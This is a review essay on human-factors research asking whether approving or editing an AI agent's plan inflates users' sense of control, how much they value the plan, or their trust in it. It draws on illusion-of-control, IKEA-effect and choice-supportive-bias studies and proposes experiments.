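Participants felt significantly more in control with the phasewise and stepwise versions, though the effect size was modest (0.42 for each). They also found it easier to step in and fix the AI's mistakes. But they were no faster, and the differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The study had only 18 participants, so it may have missed a real benefit. One reason to suspect this is that participants needed fewer hints when they could edit.

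The AI always failed when it worked alone, so every finished task depended on the user, and even people limited to chat had a good deal of actual control. Editing the plan let users exercise that control more directly, since they could change one line instead of describing the change in a message. This may be all they meant by feeling more in control.

Some edits had less effect than users expected. If someone changed an early step after editing a later one, the system rewrote the later step and dropped their edit. This surprised one participant. Another, who worried whether their changes would "propagate and stay", found chat more predictable because they knew how a message would affect the AI. Kazemitabaar and colleagues note that they measured perceived control and leave actual control to future work.

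People can also feel in control of a machine that acts by itself if they gave it instructions. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), 21 people read descriptions of four household robots and rated how much agency they would feel using each, on a five-point scale. They gave the highest ratings to a robot that the user steers by remote control. The researchers' statistical model implies that ratings were about 0.9 points lower for a robot that worked alone after the user had taught it, 1.9 lower for a fully autonomous robot, and 2.0 lower for one that a stranger operates.

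Teaching the robot seems to have preserved much of the sense of control. But the description also said that the user could take over if this robot did something wrong, so the ratings may reflect that option as much as the teaching. Also, nobody in the study used a robot. Approving an agent's plan is somewhere between teaching a robot and using an autonomous one, because the agent writes the instructions and the user approves them.

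### The lottery ticket

Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) offered a well-known explanation for why people feel in control of things they hardly affect. It proposed that people become too confident in games of chance when the games resemble games of skill. Langer defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the odds justify, and named four features that could cause it: competition, choice, familiarity and involvement.

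*The Deployment of Personal Luck* describes the best-known experiment, in which an experimenter sold lottery tickets to people at their workplaces. Some buyers chose their own ticket, and the experimenter handed one to the others. Before the draw, the experimenter asked each buyer how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

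Another of Langer's experiments is closer to reviewing a plan step by step. Some participants received their ticket information over several days and others received it all at once, according to Clark and Wohl (2021). On the day of the draw, everyone could exchange their ticket for one in a lottery with better odds. Of those who had received the information over several days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

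Suzanne Thompson's review, *Illusions of Control*, explains such results with a rule of thumb that people use to judge how much control they have. They consider whether they intended the outcome and whether their action seems connected to it. This often works because people usually intend what they cause. It fails when someone wants an outcome, acts, and gets the outcome for another reason.

Approving a plan meets both of Thompson's conditions, intention and connection. The traveller wants to get to Amsterdam, presses Accept, and sees the agent start booking flights in the order they just read. They are right to feel connected to the work, because their click started it. But they would see the same thing whether they had rewritten half the plan or only glanced at it. If they judge their control by these two conditions alone, they may feel that they determined the whole trip even if they only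 let the agent start.

### Does choosing cause the illusion?

The lottery experiment has not held up well. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, who failed in all four attempts to reproduce Langer's findings and those of a later study. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and concluded that choosing doesn't cause an illusion of control.

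They note that the prices in Langer's study have other explanations. The tickets had different football players, letters or symbols on them, so people who chose a ticket may have liked it more. They may also have expected to regret selling a ticket they had picked if it won. People could have either reason without thinking their ticket was more likely to win.

In most of the new experiments, people chose a number, color or chocolate, or received one at random, and then bet on it or rated their chances of a good result. In the first nine experiments, those who chose were no more optimistic than those who didn't. Two further experiments checked that the measures could detect an effect when choosing actually helped. In one, lottery numbers either all had the same chance of winning or had different chances that people could see. In the other, people imagined getting a chocolate from a set with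 or without labels.

| Measure | Chose | Received at random |
|---|---|---|
| Bet when all numbers were equally good | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Bet when some numbers were better | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Expected enjoyment, chocolates unlabeled (1 to 9) | 6.37 | 6.19 |
| Expected enjoyment, chocolates labeled (1 to 9) | 7.84 | 6.04 |

Choosing made people significantly more optimistic only when it let them get something better. Their optimism was therefore justified.

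A small difference did appear when Klusowski and colleagues asked for percentages. With a prize in one of three identical boxes, people who had chosen their box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, and people who had received one at random gave it 32.1%. But this can happen even if choosing changes nobody's mind. Suppose one person in ten believes from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance, while everyone else gives each box a third. If people choose, the believers all take the middle box, and the average estimate for one's own box is

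0.9 × 33.3% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 35%

If the boxes are handed out at random, the average is 33.3%. The gap is a selection effect, as is the higher confidence of people who choose to approve a plan.

To test this explanation, the researchers compared people's estimates for whichever box they thought most likely to win. If choosing caused an illusion, this estimate should have been higher among people who had chosen a box, but it wasn't. In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the last of the 17 experiments with 3,064 people. The share who thought that the boxes had unequal chances was 22.0% after choosing, 22.2% after receiving a box, and 20.7% beforehand. People who agreed with statements about fate and lucky numbers were much more likely to hold this belief, whether or not they had chosen.

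Early success may produce the illusion of control more reliably. Langer and Roth reported in 1975 that people who win early in a game of pure chance come to think they are good at predicting it. The replication database entry *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, from FORRT, lists one successful repeat of that study, with a smaller effect than expected, and one with mixed results. Similarly, a user whose first ten approved plans go well may credit their own careful reviewing, even though the agent would have done just as well without it.

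Given the newer lottery experiments, clicking Accept is unlikely on its own to make people expect a better result. This fits the experiment by He and colleagues, in which people who could edit the agent's plans were less confident than those who couldn't. But the lottery researchers measured how likely people thought they were to win, not how much influence they felt they had, and a user can feel in control of an agent while still expecting it to fail.

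### Underestimating real control

Lotteries also can't show whether people generally overestimate their influence, because someone with no control can guess too high but not too low. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore studied people who did have control. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes an experiment in which clicking a mouse changed the color of a screen 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People with little or no control thought they had more than they did. Those whose clicks worked 85% of the time thought they had less than they did, and only those with complete control judged it accurately.

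Gino and colleagues conclude that people simply estimate their control imperfectly. As an illustration, suppose someone starts from a guess of 50% and moves only halfway toward the truth:

estimated control = 50% + ½ × (actual control − 50%)

With no actual control, they estimate 25%. At 15% they estimate 32.5%, and at 85% they estimate 67.5%. One habit of mind can therefore produce an illusion of control at one end and excessive modesty at the other. (The formula is too simple for people with complete control, who in the experiment got it right.)

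These results need some caution. According to Many Co-Authors, a website that records who handled the data in Gino's joint papers, Gino handled all the data files for this paper, and Moore never had access to the raw data. But Moore reports that a new, preregistered replication of the second study largely reproduced the original results.

If the same pattern applies to agents, a user who accepts every plan without much thought would overestimate their influence, while one who regularly makes small, decisive corrections would underestimate it. For example, a traveller who corrects the date of the flight home may think that quick edit mattered little. The two users could report the same sense of control even though only the one who made corrections had much effect on the outcome.

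### Settings that do nothing

Software can also make people happier by offering controls that don't work. For their 2018 paper *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues built an experimental social media feed with settings for adjusting what appeared in it. Some settings worked, and others had random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

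Users can't easily tell whether a feed has changed because of a setting or because people have posted different things. Some edits to a plan are just as hard to check. A traveller who asks for a "pleasant" hotel will probably find something pleasant about whichever one they get. But if they change a date, they will soon see from the confirmation email whether the agent obeyed. Placebo controls should therefore work best for vague preferences and worst for dates, prices and names.

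Even a little real control can change whether people use a machine's work. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that made mistakes but was better than most people. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. People who could make adjustments were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were.

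This is the strongest reason to think that an edit button could raise users' trust in an agent as well as their comfort. In the forecasting experiments, the extra reliance helped because people who used the algorithm made better forecasts. But if people care mainly about being able to adjust something, they might also accept a bad algorithm more readily. An edit button could then make users more willing to rely on flawed plans as well as sound ones.

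The kind of control also matters. Cheng and Chouldechova, in a 2023 paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the test of adjustable forecasts and mostly confirmed the earlier result. They then gave other people a say in the process of building the algorithm. Choosing the type of algorithm made people more willing to use it, but choosing what information it used did not. Combining a say in the process with adjustable forecasts worked no better than either alone. Editing a plan is more like having a say in the process than adjusting a forecast, so it may not have the effect Dietvorst and colleagues found.

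### An unpressed brake

The simplest explanation is that the spreadsheet users felt in control because they had some control. Participants who left the plan alone could still have changed it. Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and consider it a benefit in its own right. Many participants may have left the plan alone because they had already answered the agent's questions and liked the result.

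Whether this sense of control is an illusion depends on what the user believes. Suppose ten of 100 plans contain a serious error. The user notices and corrects four of the errors, and the agent follows three of the corrections. The user is largely right to believe "I could have changed any of these plans", although that ability is little help with errors they don't notice. They are mostly wrong to believe "these tasks went well because I checked them", since their checking rescued three tasks and missed six errors.

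The spreadsheet study gives one reason to suspect that participants overestimated their influence. The agent chose the questions, and most participants answered them and then accepted the resulting plan. Kumar and colleagues worry that the spreadsheets may therefore have reflected the agent's idea of what mattered. Someone who chooses between a monthly and a weekly budget makes a real choice, but may never consider whether the budget should also track their debts. They may feel that they designed the spreadsheet when they only answered the agent's questions.

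But the study can't show that this happened, because the spreadsheets from the two modes could also be similar if users had a lot of influence in both. For example, if a person wants a monthly budget with a savings chart and gets one both times, the results will look alike because that person determined both.

People may also want an agent to ask them first for reasons unrelated to influencing what it does. In *Assistant or Actor?*, students regretted letting an agent act without showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result as successful. They were bothered that it had gone beyond what they would have authorized. Someone whose assistant sends a good email to their professor without asking can reasonably object, and a chance to approve the email would have answered the objection even if they hadn't changed a word. Feeling in control in this sense means having given permission,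 so users who approve a plan without changing it aren't mistaken to feel in control.

### Testing edits that don't work

A researcher could find out how far users' sense of control exceeds their influence by varying whether an agent follows users' edits. Klusowski and colleagues' lotteries with equal and unequal numbers are a good model because they vary both whether people have a choice and whether the choice matters.

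In such an experiment, everyone would review the same mix of sound and flawed plans in a simulation, so that no real bookings go wrong. The researcher would randomly assign participants to four groups. One group could only read the plans. The other three could edit them, but the agent would never follow the edits in one group, follow them half the time in another, and always follow them in the third. The researcher would tell participants which rule applied to them and check that they understood. Before seeing any results, participants would estimate the share of tasks in which they will have changed what the agent does.

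The researcher also needs to know how many tasks had different results because of the participants' edits. An agent can give different results on two runs of the same plan, so running the original and edited plans once each isn't enough. Running each version several times would show which differences come from the edits and which are chance. Subtracting the true share of changed tasks from the participants' estimate gives the excess. The following results are invented.

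| Group | Tasks users changed | Tasks users thought they changed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't edit | 0% | 5% | 5 points |
| Agent never follows edits | 0% | 15% | 15 points |
| Agent follows half of the edits | 10% | 16% | 6 points |
| Agent always follows edits | 20% | 17% | −3 points |

In this example, an edit button that does nothing adds 10 points to the influence people feel they have, and making the button work adds only two more, so their feeling of control comes mostly from having a button. People with the most control also underestimate it slightly, as did people whose clicks worked 85% of the time in Gino and colleagues' experiment. If the estimates were instead 5%, 5%, 12% and 20%, a button that does nothing would not make people feel more influential, and users would have a fairly accurate sense of their influence.

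Participants need to know whether their edits work. If the researcher secretly disabled the button, people who felt in control would be making a reasonable mistake, because buttons usually do something. The settings in Vaccaro and colleagues' study leave open the possibility that participants made this mistake. A fifth group with a secretly disabled button would show how much control people infer from seeing one. The group that knows its edits have no effect would show whether people still feel any control without that mistaken belief.

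For participants who edit nothing, the researcher could instead pick a step in the plan and ask, "If you had changed Wednesday to Thursday here, which day would the agent have booked?" The researcher could then make that change and run the agent to check the answer. A participant who answers correctly understands the control they have, even if they never use it.

Participants should also say how much they trust each plan. If a button they know to be useless raises their trust in sound and flawed plans equally, their sense of control has inflated their trust. If it raises only their sense of control, the button is harmless, at least for trust. A working button might also raise trust in flawed plans that people have read but not corrected. That result would be more worrying, because real products have working buttons.

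## Does helping to write a plan make people overvalue it?

A user who edits a plan may value it more because they helped make it, a tendency called the IKEA effect. If so, a traveller who rewrites one step of the Amsterdam trip will think more highly of the whole plan, including the wrong flight, than one who only accepts it.

### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

*The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2011) named people's tendency to value things more when they have made them themselves. In its first experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected a ready-made one, then bid for it. They bought the box only if their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, and they paid that price rather than their bid, so they had no reason to bid more or less than the box was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average, 63% more than the others' 48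 cents. The boxes were all alike, so the builders weren't paying extra for one that suited them better.

The second experiment compared how much people valued their own work with how much others valued it. Participants folded a paper crane or frog from an instruction sheet and bid an average of 23 cents for it. Other people bid 5 cents for the same cranes and frogs, and 27 cents for ones made by experienced folders.

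The people who folded cranes may have known that their cranes were poor but wanted to keep them anyway. To check this, the researchers asked another 14 students to fold a crane, bid on it, and guess what the average student would bid. They bid 19 cents and guessed 21, so they seem to have believed that others would value the cranes about as much as they did. This small check is the closest the paper comes to measuring inflated trust, because a guess about other people's bids can be wrong.

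In the third experiment, 118 people worked in pairs with Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. Each person bid on their own set and on their partner's, which was a different animal or a helicopter.

| What participants did | Bid on own set | Bid on partner's set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received it ready-made | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built it, then took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

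Only people who built their set and left it standing bid significantly more for it than for their partner's. People who took their set apart had handled it for longer, so neither the time spent nor the handling can explain the higher bids.

In the last experiment, 39 people worked on an IKEA box, but some had to stop two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46, and those who stopped early bid $0.59. Norton and colleagues conclude that work raises the value of a thing only when the work succeeds. The Lego experiment supports this better than the box experiment. People may reasonably pay less for a box they still have to finish. Also, no group received a ready-made box, so we can't tell whether the unfinished work added any value.

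### Does the effect hold up?

Later studies mostly support the IKEA effect, though it is probably smaller than it first seemed. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017) found it again in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*. In *When and how does labour lead to love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood found that five- and six-year-olds valued a foam monster they had built more than an identical one. Three- and four-year-olds didn't show the effect.

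Pelled's doctoral dissertation, *When labor leads to persuasion* (2023), combined 45 studies of how making a product changes its value to the maker. The average effect was 0.57 standard deviations, about the same as in the first box experiment, where the 30-cent gap between the groups was 0.57 times the typical spread in bids. Studies with weak results seem to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the average to 0.38.

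The kind of product may matter. The effect was largest, at 0.75, for physical things that people assembled without customizing. For digital things, it was 0.63 when people customized them and 0.29 when they didn't, though the true value of the latter could be zero. Editing a plan is most like customizing something digital, so the effect on plans could be fairly large. But part of the 0.63 may come from people getting a product they like better.

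### Why people overvalue what they make

Psychologists disagree about why people overvalue things they help make. One idea is that people justify their effort by deciding the result was worth it. In a 1959 experiment by Aronson and Mills, women who went through a more embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group rated its dull discussion more highly. But effort doesn't explain the children's results well. Marsh and colleagues had 128 children either build a whole monster with ten pieces or finish a half-built one with five, and the extra work didn't make them value it more. However, the children may have enjoyed the building too much to think of it as work.

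Another idea is that people value a finished object because it makes them feel competent. This would explain why taking the Lego apart weakened the effect. Pelled found no sign that the effect was larger when making the product improved people's self-image more, but only four studies had measured this.

A third possibility is that making a thing gives people a feeling of owning it, even if they don't legally own it. Sarstedt and colleagues favor this explanation, and in Pelled's analysis the IKEA effect was larger in studies where making the product increased the feeling of ownership more. Marsh and colleagues told 64 children that their monsters would have to stay on the museum wall, and the children still overvalued them. That counts against legal ownership as the cause, but it doesn't rule out a feeling of ownership, because a child can still feel that a monster in a museum is theirs.

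Finally, people may value what they make because it suits their taste. This can't be the whole explanation, since the effect appears even when everyone builds the same box. But it probably matters a great deal for plans, because users edit plans to get what they want.

### A better hotel and the same wrong flight

Suppose the traveller changes step 3 to ask for a quiet hotel on a canal instead of one near the conference, and leaves the return flight on Wednesday. They now like the plan more because it includes the hotel they wanted, which is a good reason and not a bias. Someone who would rather sleep next door to the conference will like the plan less, for an equally good reason.

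Liking the plan more is also different from believing that it will work. Suppose that a trip that goes right is worth £200 to the traveller, that one that goes wrong is worth nothing, and that they are 75% sure the plan is right. They should be willing to pay up to

0.75 × £200 = £150

for the agent to carry it out. After changing the hotel, they are willing to pay £180. This could be because the trip is now worth more to them:

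0.75 × £240 = £180

Or it could be because they have become surer that it will go right:

0.90 × £200 = £180

The traveller's trust is inflated only in the second case, because changing the hotel did nothing to fix the flight. In the first case, some of the extra £40 may reflect a better hotel, and some may reflect attachment to a plan they worked on. This attachment, known as the IKEA effect, could make the traveller pay too much or turn down a better plan. But it would make them less likely to check the return date only if it also made them surer that the plan was right.

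The classic experiments measured how much people liked an object, such as a storage box, or how much they would pay for it. They didn't measure trust, and a plan can be wrong in ways that a storage box can't, so the results can't show whether editing a plan makes people trust it too much.

To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask participants which hotel they prefer before showing them a plan. A randomly chosen half would then change the hotel themselves, and the rest would get a plan with the change already made, so both groups would have the hotel they wanted. If the first group offered more money for the plan, they would be overvaluing their own work. If they also gave the trip a higher chance of going right, their trust would be inflated. The researcher would need to tell the second group that the researcher, not the agent, had made the change, or they might trust the agent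 more for seeming to guess their taste.

### Attached to a portfolio

An experiment with investments did measure both value and belief. In *MyPortfolio* (Brunner, Gamm and Mill, 2022), each of 496 online participants built one of two investment portfolios by adjusting the mix of assets until its return and risk matched a target. Only one mix was correct, so nobody could build a portfolio to their own taste. For both portfolios, including the one they hadn't built, participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell and predicted the value a month later. They also gave a range for that value, which showed how risky they thought the portfolio was.

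The typical participant found building a portfolio rather complex and felt proud of finishing it. People also became more attached to the portfolio they had built, typically describing themselves as "moderately attached" to it and "slightly attached" to the other. But they valued their own only 0.14% more, and the true difference is unlikely to be above 0.54%. They didn't expect significantly higher returns or lower risk from it, and building a portfolio didn't significantly change how they revised their predictions after news of a gain or a loss.

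So people can feel attached to something they built, and proud of it, without believing it will do better. If the same is true of plans, a traveller who has edited the plan may be fond of it and still judge its chances of success as realistically as anyone else.

Plans may leave more room for wishful thinking than portfolios, though. Brunner and colleagues showed participants a chart of each portfolio's possible payoffs just before asking for a price, which made it easy to give a realistic answer, but the traveller has no such chart. Participants also built the portfolio to someone else's specification, while people who edit a plan usually do so because they think their version is better. People may therefore be surer of a plan they edited than of a portfolio they assembled.

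### Stories the AI wrote

With AI, too, people seem to like contributing more than just approving. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2024) asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story by themselves one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. It randomly assigned each student one of three ways of using ChatGPT. One group let the AI produce the idea, outline, draft and edits, and could only confirm or reject them. Another group came up with the idea and outline without AI, then had the AI write the story. The third worked with the AI throughout.

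The students who could only confirm or reject were the least satisfied with the writing process and with the AI's help. In essays about the experience, they also expressed less pride in their stories than the other two groups did. One wrote that they were "far from proud of" the result. Hosanagar and Ahn liken this to the IKEA effect.

But the students may have been right about their stories. Independent readers and fellow students rated the stories on a seven-point scale. From the first day to the second, ratings of the confirm-only group's stories changed less favorably, by 0.43 points, than ratings of stories by students who worked with the AI throughout. The gap with students who wrote their own outlines was 0.27 points, which could be due to chance. If there were an IKEA effect, contributors would rate their own stories more highly than other people did, as the paper folders did with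 their cranes. The survey questions were about the writing process instead, so the answers can't show this.

Some of the differences in satisfaction are also uncertain. For example, the confirm-only group's average rating of how flexible the process was fell from 5.10 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, but that change wasn't significantly different from the other groups' changes. The researchers also told these students not to offer any ideas of their own, which is stricter than most plan modes, where a user who rejects an agent's plan can usually say why.

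### Whose plan is it?

If a feeling of ownership drives the IKEA effect, it matters how much of a plan the user feels is theirs. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025), 18 writers tried an AI writing assistant and then discussed it in interviews. The researchers identified three kinds of ownership, based on the text's style, its ideas, and the effort of writing it. They also cite earlier studies in which people felt less ownership when they wrote less of the text or when the AI supplied ideas. In another study, having an AI suggest whole paragraphs may have improved the writing, but it made people feel less ownership of it.

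A travel plan has hardly any style, and an agent that writes all six steps does most of the work. But the idea of the trip belongs to the traveller, who chose Amsterdam and the conference before the agent started writing. People who only approve a plan may therefore already feel that it is partly theirs. If so, approvers and editors would differ less in how much they value the plan than people who built a box and people who only inspected one differed in how much they valued the box.

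Users may also become attached to the agent rather than to the plan. In *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?*, Tsumura and Yamada (2023) had people build a Lego robot, either alone or with a partner, and their empathy for the robot rose in both cases. Since both groups built a robot, the rise may have come partly from spending time with it. Tsumura and Yamada also describe an experiment by Sun and Sundar, in which people who set up a robot themselves tended to rate it more highly. Feeling ownership and accomplishment seemed to raise their ratings, while finding setup a chore lowered them.

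People can like a robot or feel for it without trusting its work. Wald and colleagues did measure trust, in a study that Tsumura and Yamada also summarize, and found that customizing a chatbot didn't directly affect it. Any effect seemed to depend on whether people saw the chatbot as more humanlike.

### Missed errors in shared work

If helping to write something makes people less critical of it, they should leave more errors in it. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in cover letters that 48 people wrote with an AI assistant, though it didn't vary how much people contributed. The assistant suggested the next sentence, and the researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of its suggestions. Beforehand, they randomly assigned people to watch either a video on how to use the assistant or one that also explained how it worked.

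People who had learned how the assistant worked found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the system made them trust it too much. The result needs some caution because a pilot study with eight people suggested the opposite, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who saw the explanation, compared with 22% for the others.

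If the main result is right, editing a plan could make users less careful even if they take no pride in their own work. Someone who has changed a few steps and seen the agent adapt may feel they understand how it plans, and so check the remaining steps less closely.

### Predictions for plans

If the IKEA effect applies to plans, people who edit a plan should overvalue it more than people who only approve it. This is plausible for how much they like the plan. The agent usually writes most of the plan, but the effect seems to persist when work is shared. In *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect* (Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser), 128 British and Indian children built foam monsters, either alone or in pairs that shared one monster. They overvalued a shared monster about as much as one they had built alone. But each child in a pair had half of the pieces, a much larger share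 of the work than changing one hotel in a travel plan.

The findings on trust don't support the prediction that helping to write a plan makes people overvalue it. People who edited the plan in He and colleagues' experiment were less confident in the planning than those who only read it, and building a portfolio didn't make people expect more from it.

Effort justification also predicts that people who work more on a plan will overvalue it more. The evidence is mostly against this. Children who attached ten pieces to a toy monster valued it no more than those who attached five, and people were about as willing to use an algorithm whether they could adjust its forecasts slightly or a lot.

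If a little work is enough to make people overvalue a plan, a small edit could have most of the effect of a large one. Norton and colleagues write that cake mixes became more popular in the 1950s after manufacturers required cooks to add an egg, though they note that this was probably not the only reason. A company could ask users to fill in one trivial detail of every plan, and users might like the plans more even though the added detail didn't improve them.

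The Lego experiment suggests that edits users abandon won't make them overvalue a plan. A traveller who switches to the canal hotel and then switches back has done some work but left the plan unchanged, like someone who builds a Lego duck and takes it apart. That traveller should value the plan about as much as one who never edited it. Nobody seems to have tested this with plans. The test would be fairly easy because both travellers end up with the same plan, so a better fit can't explain any difference in how much they value it.

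It is less clear when a plan counts as finished. A Lego duck is finished when the last piece is on, but an edited plan could count as finished when the user accepts it or only when they get home from Amsterdam. In the first case, editors could start to overvalue the plan as soon as they press Accept. In the second, the effect would come too late to stop them from noticing the wrong flight before the agent books it. Researchers could help settle this by asking editors what the plan is worth to them just before they accept it, just after, and again when the agent has finished.

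## Does saying yes to a plan make people defend it?

People may think better of an option because they chose it, an effect psychologists call choice-supportive bias. A traveller who presses Accept on the Amsterdam plan has made a choice, even though they didn't build the plan. If approving a plan triggers this bias, the traveller will like the plan more just after pressing Accept than just before. They may also explain away a later sign of trouble, such as a reminder that the conference's last session is on Thursday afternoon.

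### Remembering the better roommate

Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, had students choose between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates, each described by a list of good and bad features. One roommate was good at resolving conflicts but often drank until they passed out at parties. The other had a car to lend but left dirty laundry around. After 5 to 45 minutes of unrelated questionnaires, the students saw a list of features and said whether each had belonged to the first option, the second or neither.

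Students tended to credit good features to the option they had chosen. The researchers measured this by adding up the attributions that favored a student's choice and subtracting those that favored the other option. They compared each result with the average student's, so a roommate whom everyone remembered favorably didn't count as evidence of bias. Students' memories favored their own choice by 0.22 to 0.44 standard deviations, depending on the scenario.

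The bias mostly concerned good features. Students were less inclined to attribute bad features to the option they had rejected, and they remembered bad features better in general. The test list also included some features that neither option had, and in three of the five groups students attributed even these in a way that favored their choice. If memory for plans works the same way, a user who notices a flaw before approving a plan will probably remember it, but may also remember a strength the plan never had, such as free cancellation at the hotel.

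Choosing may not have caused any of this. A student who picked the roommate with the car presumably already liked that one better, and that alone could have biased their memory. The same three researchers later compared 47 students who chose between houses, roommates and cars with 47 who imagined being assigned one of each. Students remembered the options they chose in a favorable light, but not the ones they were assigned. Existing preferences could explain this result too, because students who get a house at random will often get the one they like less.

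Two other experiments avoid the problem. In *Memory attributions for choices*, researchers told some people that they had chosen an option they had actually rejected. Those people's memories then favored the option they believed they had chosen. In *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, Benney and Henkel picked options at random but told some people that they were getting the one that best suited their personality. These people remembered their assigned options about as favorably as others remembered their own choices. People seem to expect an option to have had good features if they think somebody picked it for good reasons.

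Users presumably expect an agent to plan in their interest too, so a traveller who never saw an Accept button might remember the plan as favourably as one who pressed it.

### A toaster or a coffee-maker

Ratings can also change after a choice. In Brehm's 1956 study, *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, women at the University of Minnesota rated eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio. Those given a choice then picked one of two products to keep and rated all eight again. Some chose between products they had rated almost equally, and others between products two or three points apart on the eight-point scale. Another group received a product as a gift instead.

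Among women who read short reports on the products before rating them again, choosing between two similarly rated products raised the rating of the chosen one by 0.38 points and lowered the rating of the rejected one by 0.41, after Brehm adjusted for the usual drift in ratings. Ratings of a product received as a gift didn't change. Brehm explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A woman who chooses the toaster knows that it has faults and that the coffee-maker had merits, and she can ease the discomfort by thinking better of the toaster and worse of the coffee-maker.

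### A gap without a change of mind

For decades, psychologists repeated this experiment and got the same result. Then Chen and Risen (2010) argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed.

Suppose 100 people rate two posters in a hurry, and all of them give both posters 6 out of 10. In fact, half of them slightly prefer the Monet and half slightly prefer the Van Gogh. Each takes the poster they prefer. When they rate the posters again, they give an average of 6.5 to the one they took and 5.5 to the other. A gap of one point has opened between chosen and rejected posters, but all that has happened is that the second ratings captured a preference the first ones missed. The average rating of the Monet across all 100 people is still

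(50 × 6.5 + 50 × 5.5) / 100 = 6

This is a selection effect, since the researcher sorts people by a choice that already reflects what they like.

Brehm's gift group doesn't solve the problem. Brehm left out 48 women who chose the product they had rated lower. Some women in the gift group would have done the same, but nobody asked them to choose, so none of them were left out. The first ratings of the remaining women who chose were therefore more likely than the gift group's to match which product they preferred.

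Chen and Risen tested their argument by having students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half of the students made this choice before the second ranking, and the other half made it afterward. The table shows how many places the chosen print moved up plus how many the rejected one moved down.

| Experiment | Chose between the rankings | Chose after both rankings |
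|---|---|---|
| 80 students, small chance of getting the print | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| 100 students, promised the print | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The prints in the last column moved apart before anyone had chosen between them, so the choice can't have caused it. In the first experiment, the two groups didn't differ significantly. In the second, choosing may have added about one place, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

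*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi) identifies a mistake in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof, though part of the result can be saved. The art print experiments don't depend on the proof.

### What survives the objection

Researchers have since found several ways to test whether choosing something makes people like it more, or whether they simply choose what they already like. Most of these tests still show that choosing has an effect. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that it was explained by studies with no effect going unpublished.

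In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people rated vacation destinations before and after a blind choice, which their existing preferences couldn't have guided, and their ratings still changed. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still rated the destinations they had chosen more highly three years later, but not if a computer had told them what to choose.

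But the effect disappeared in a large experiment with real money. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, gave people eight gambles, each paired with a plainly better or worse version. Nearly everyone takes the better gamble, so the researchers could randomly assign people to choose or reject the originals. Each person then chose between each original gamble and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. People who had earlier chosen the originals picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, compared with 6.02 for people who had rejected them.

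These results are compatible because the choices differed. Picking Greece over Thailand means giving something up, which people may want to justify, whereas taking the better of two gambles needs no justification. The gambles also came with exact odds, which left little room for wishful thinking. Choosing an option probably makes people like it slightly more when the choice involves a real sacrifice and the option's merits are vague. But these studies, like the IKEA effect experiments, measured liking rather than trust.

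People may not need to make a choice for their ratings of two options to move apart. *Spreading of Alternatives Without a Perception of Choice* (Munz, Greenberg and Morwitz, 2024) reports three studies in which this happened although people neither chose between the options nor believed they had.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

People will even defend a choice they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the faces, then asked people to explain why they had picked the one now in front of them. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down. The researchers call this choice blindness. According to the British Psychological Society, interviews afterward confirmed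 that people had missed the swap and weren't just too embarrassed to mention it.

The same trick works with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), people chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again and explained it. The researchers had switched the containers' contents, and people noticed no more than a third of the time. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half of the switches.

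Choice blindness also offers an answer to Chen and Risen, because the researcher, not the participant's taste, determines which option the participant believes they chose. Johansson et al. (2013) used it this way and concluded that choices can affect later preferences.

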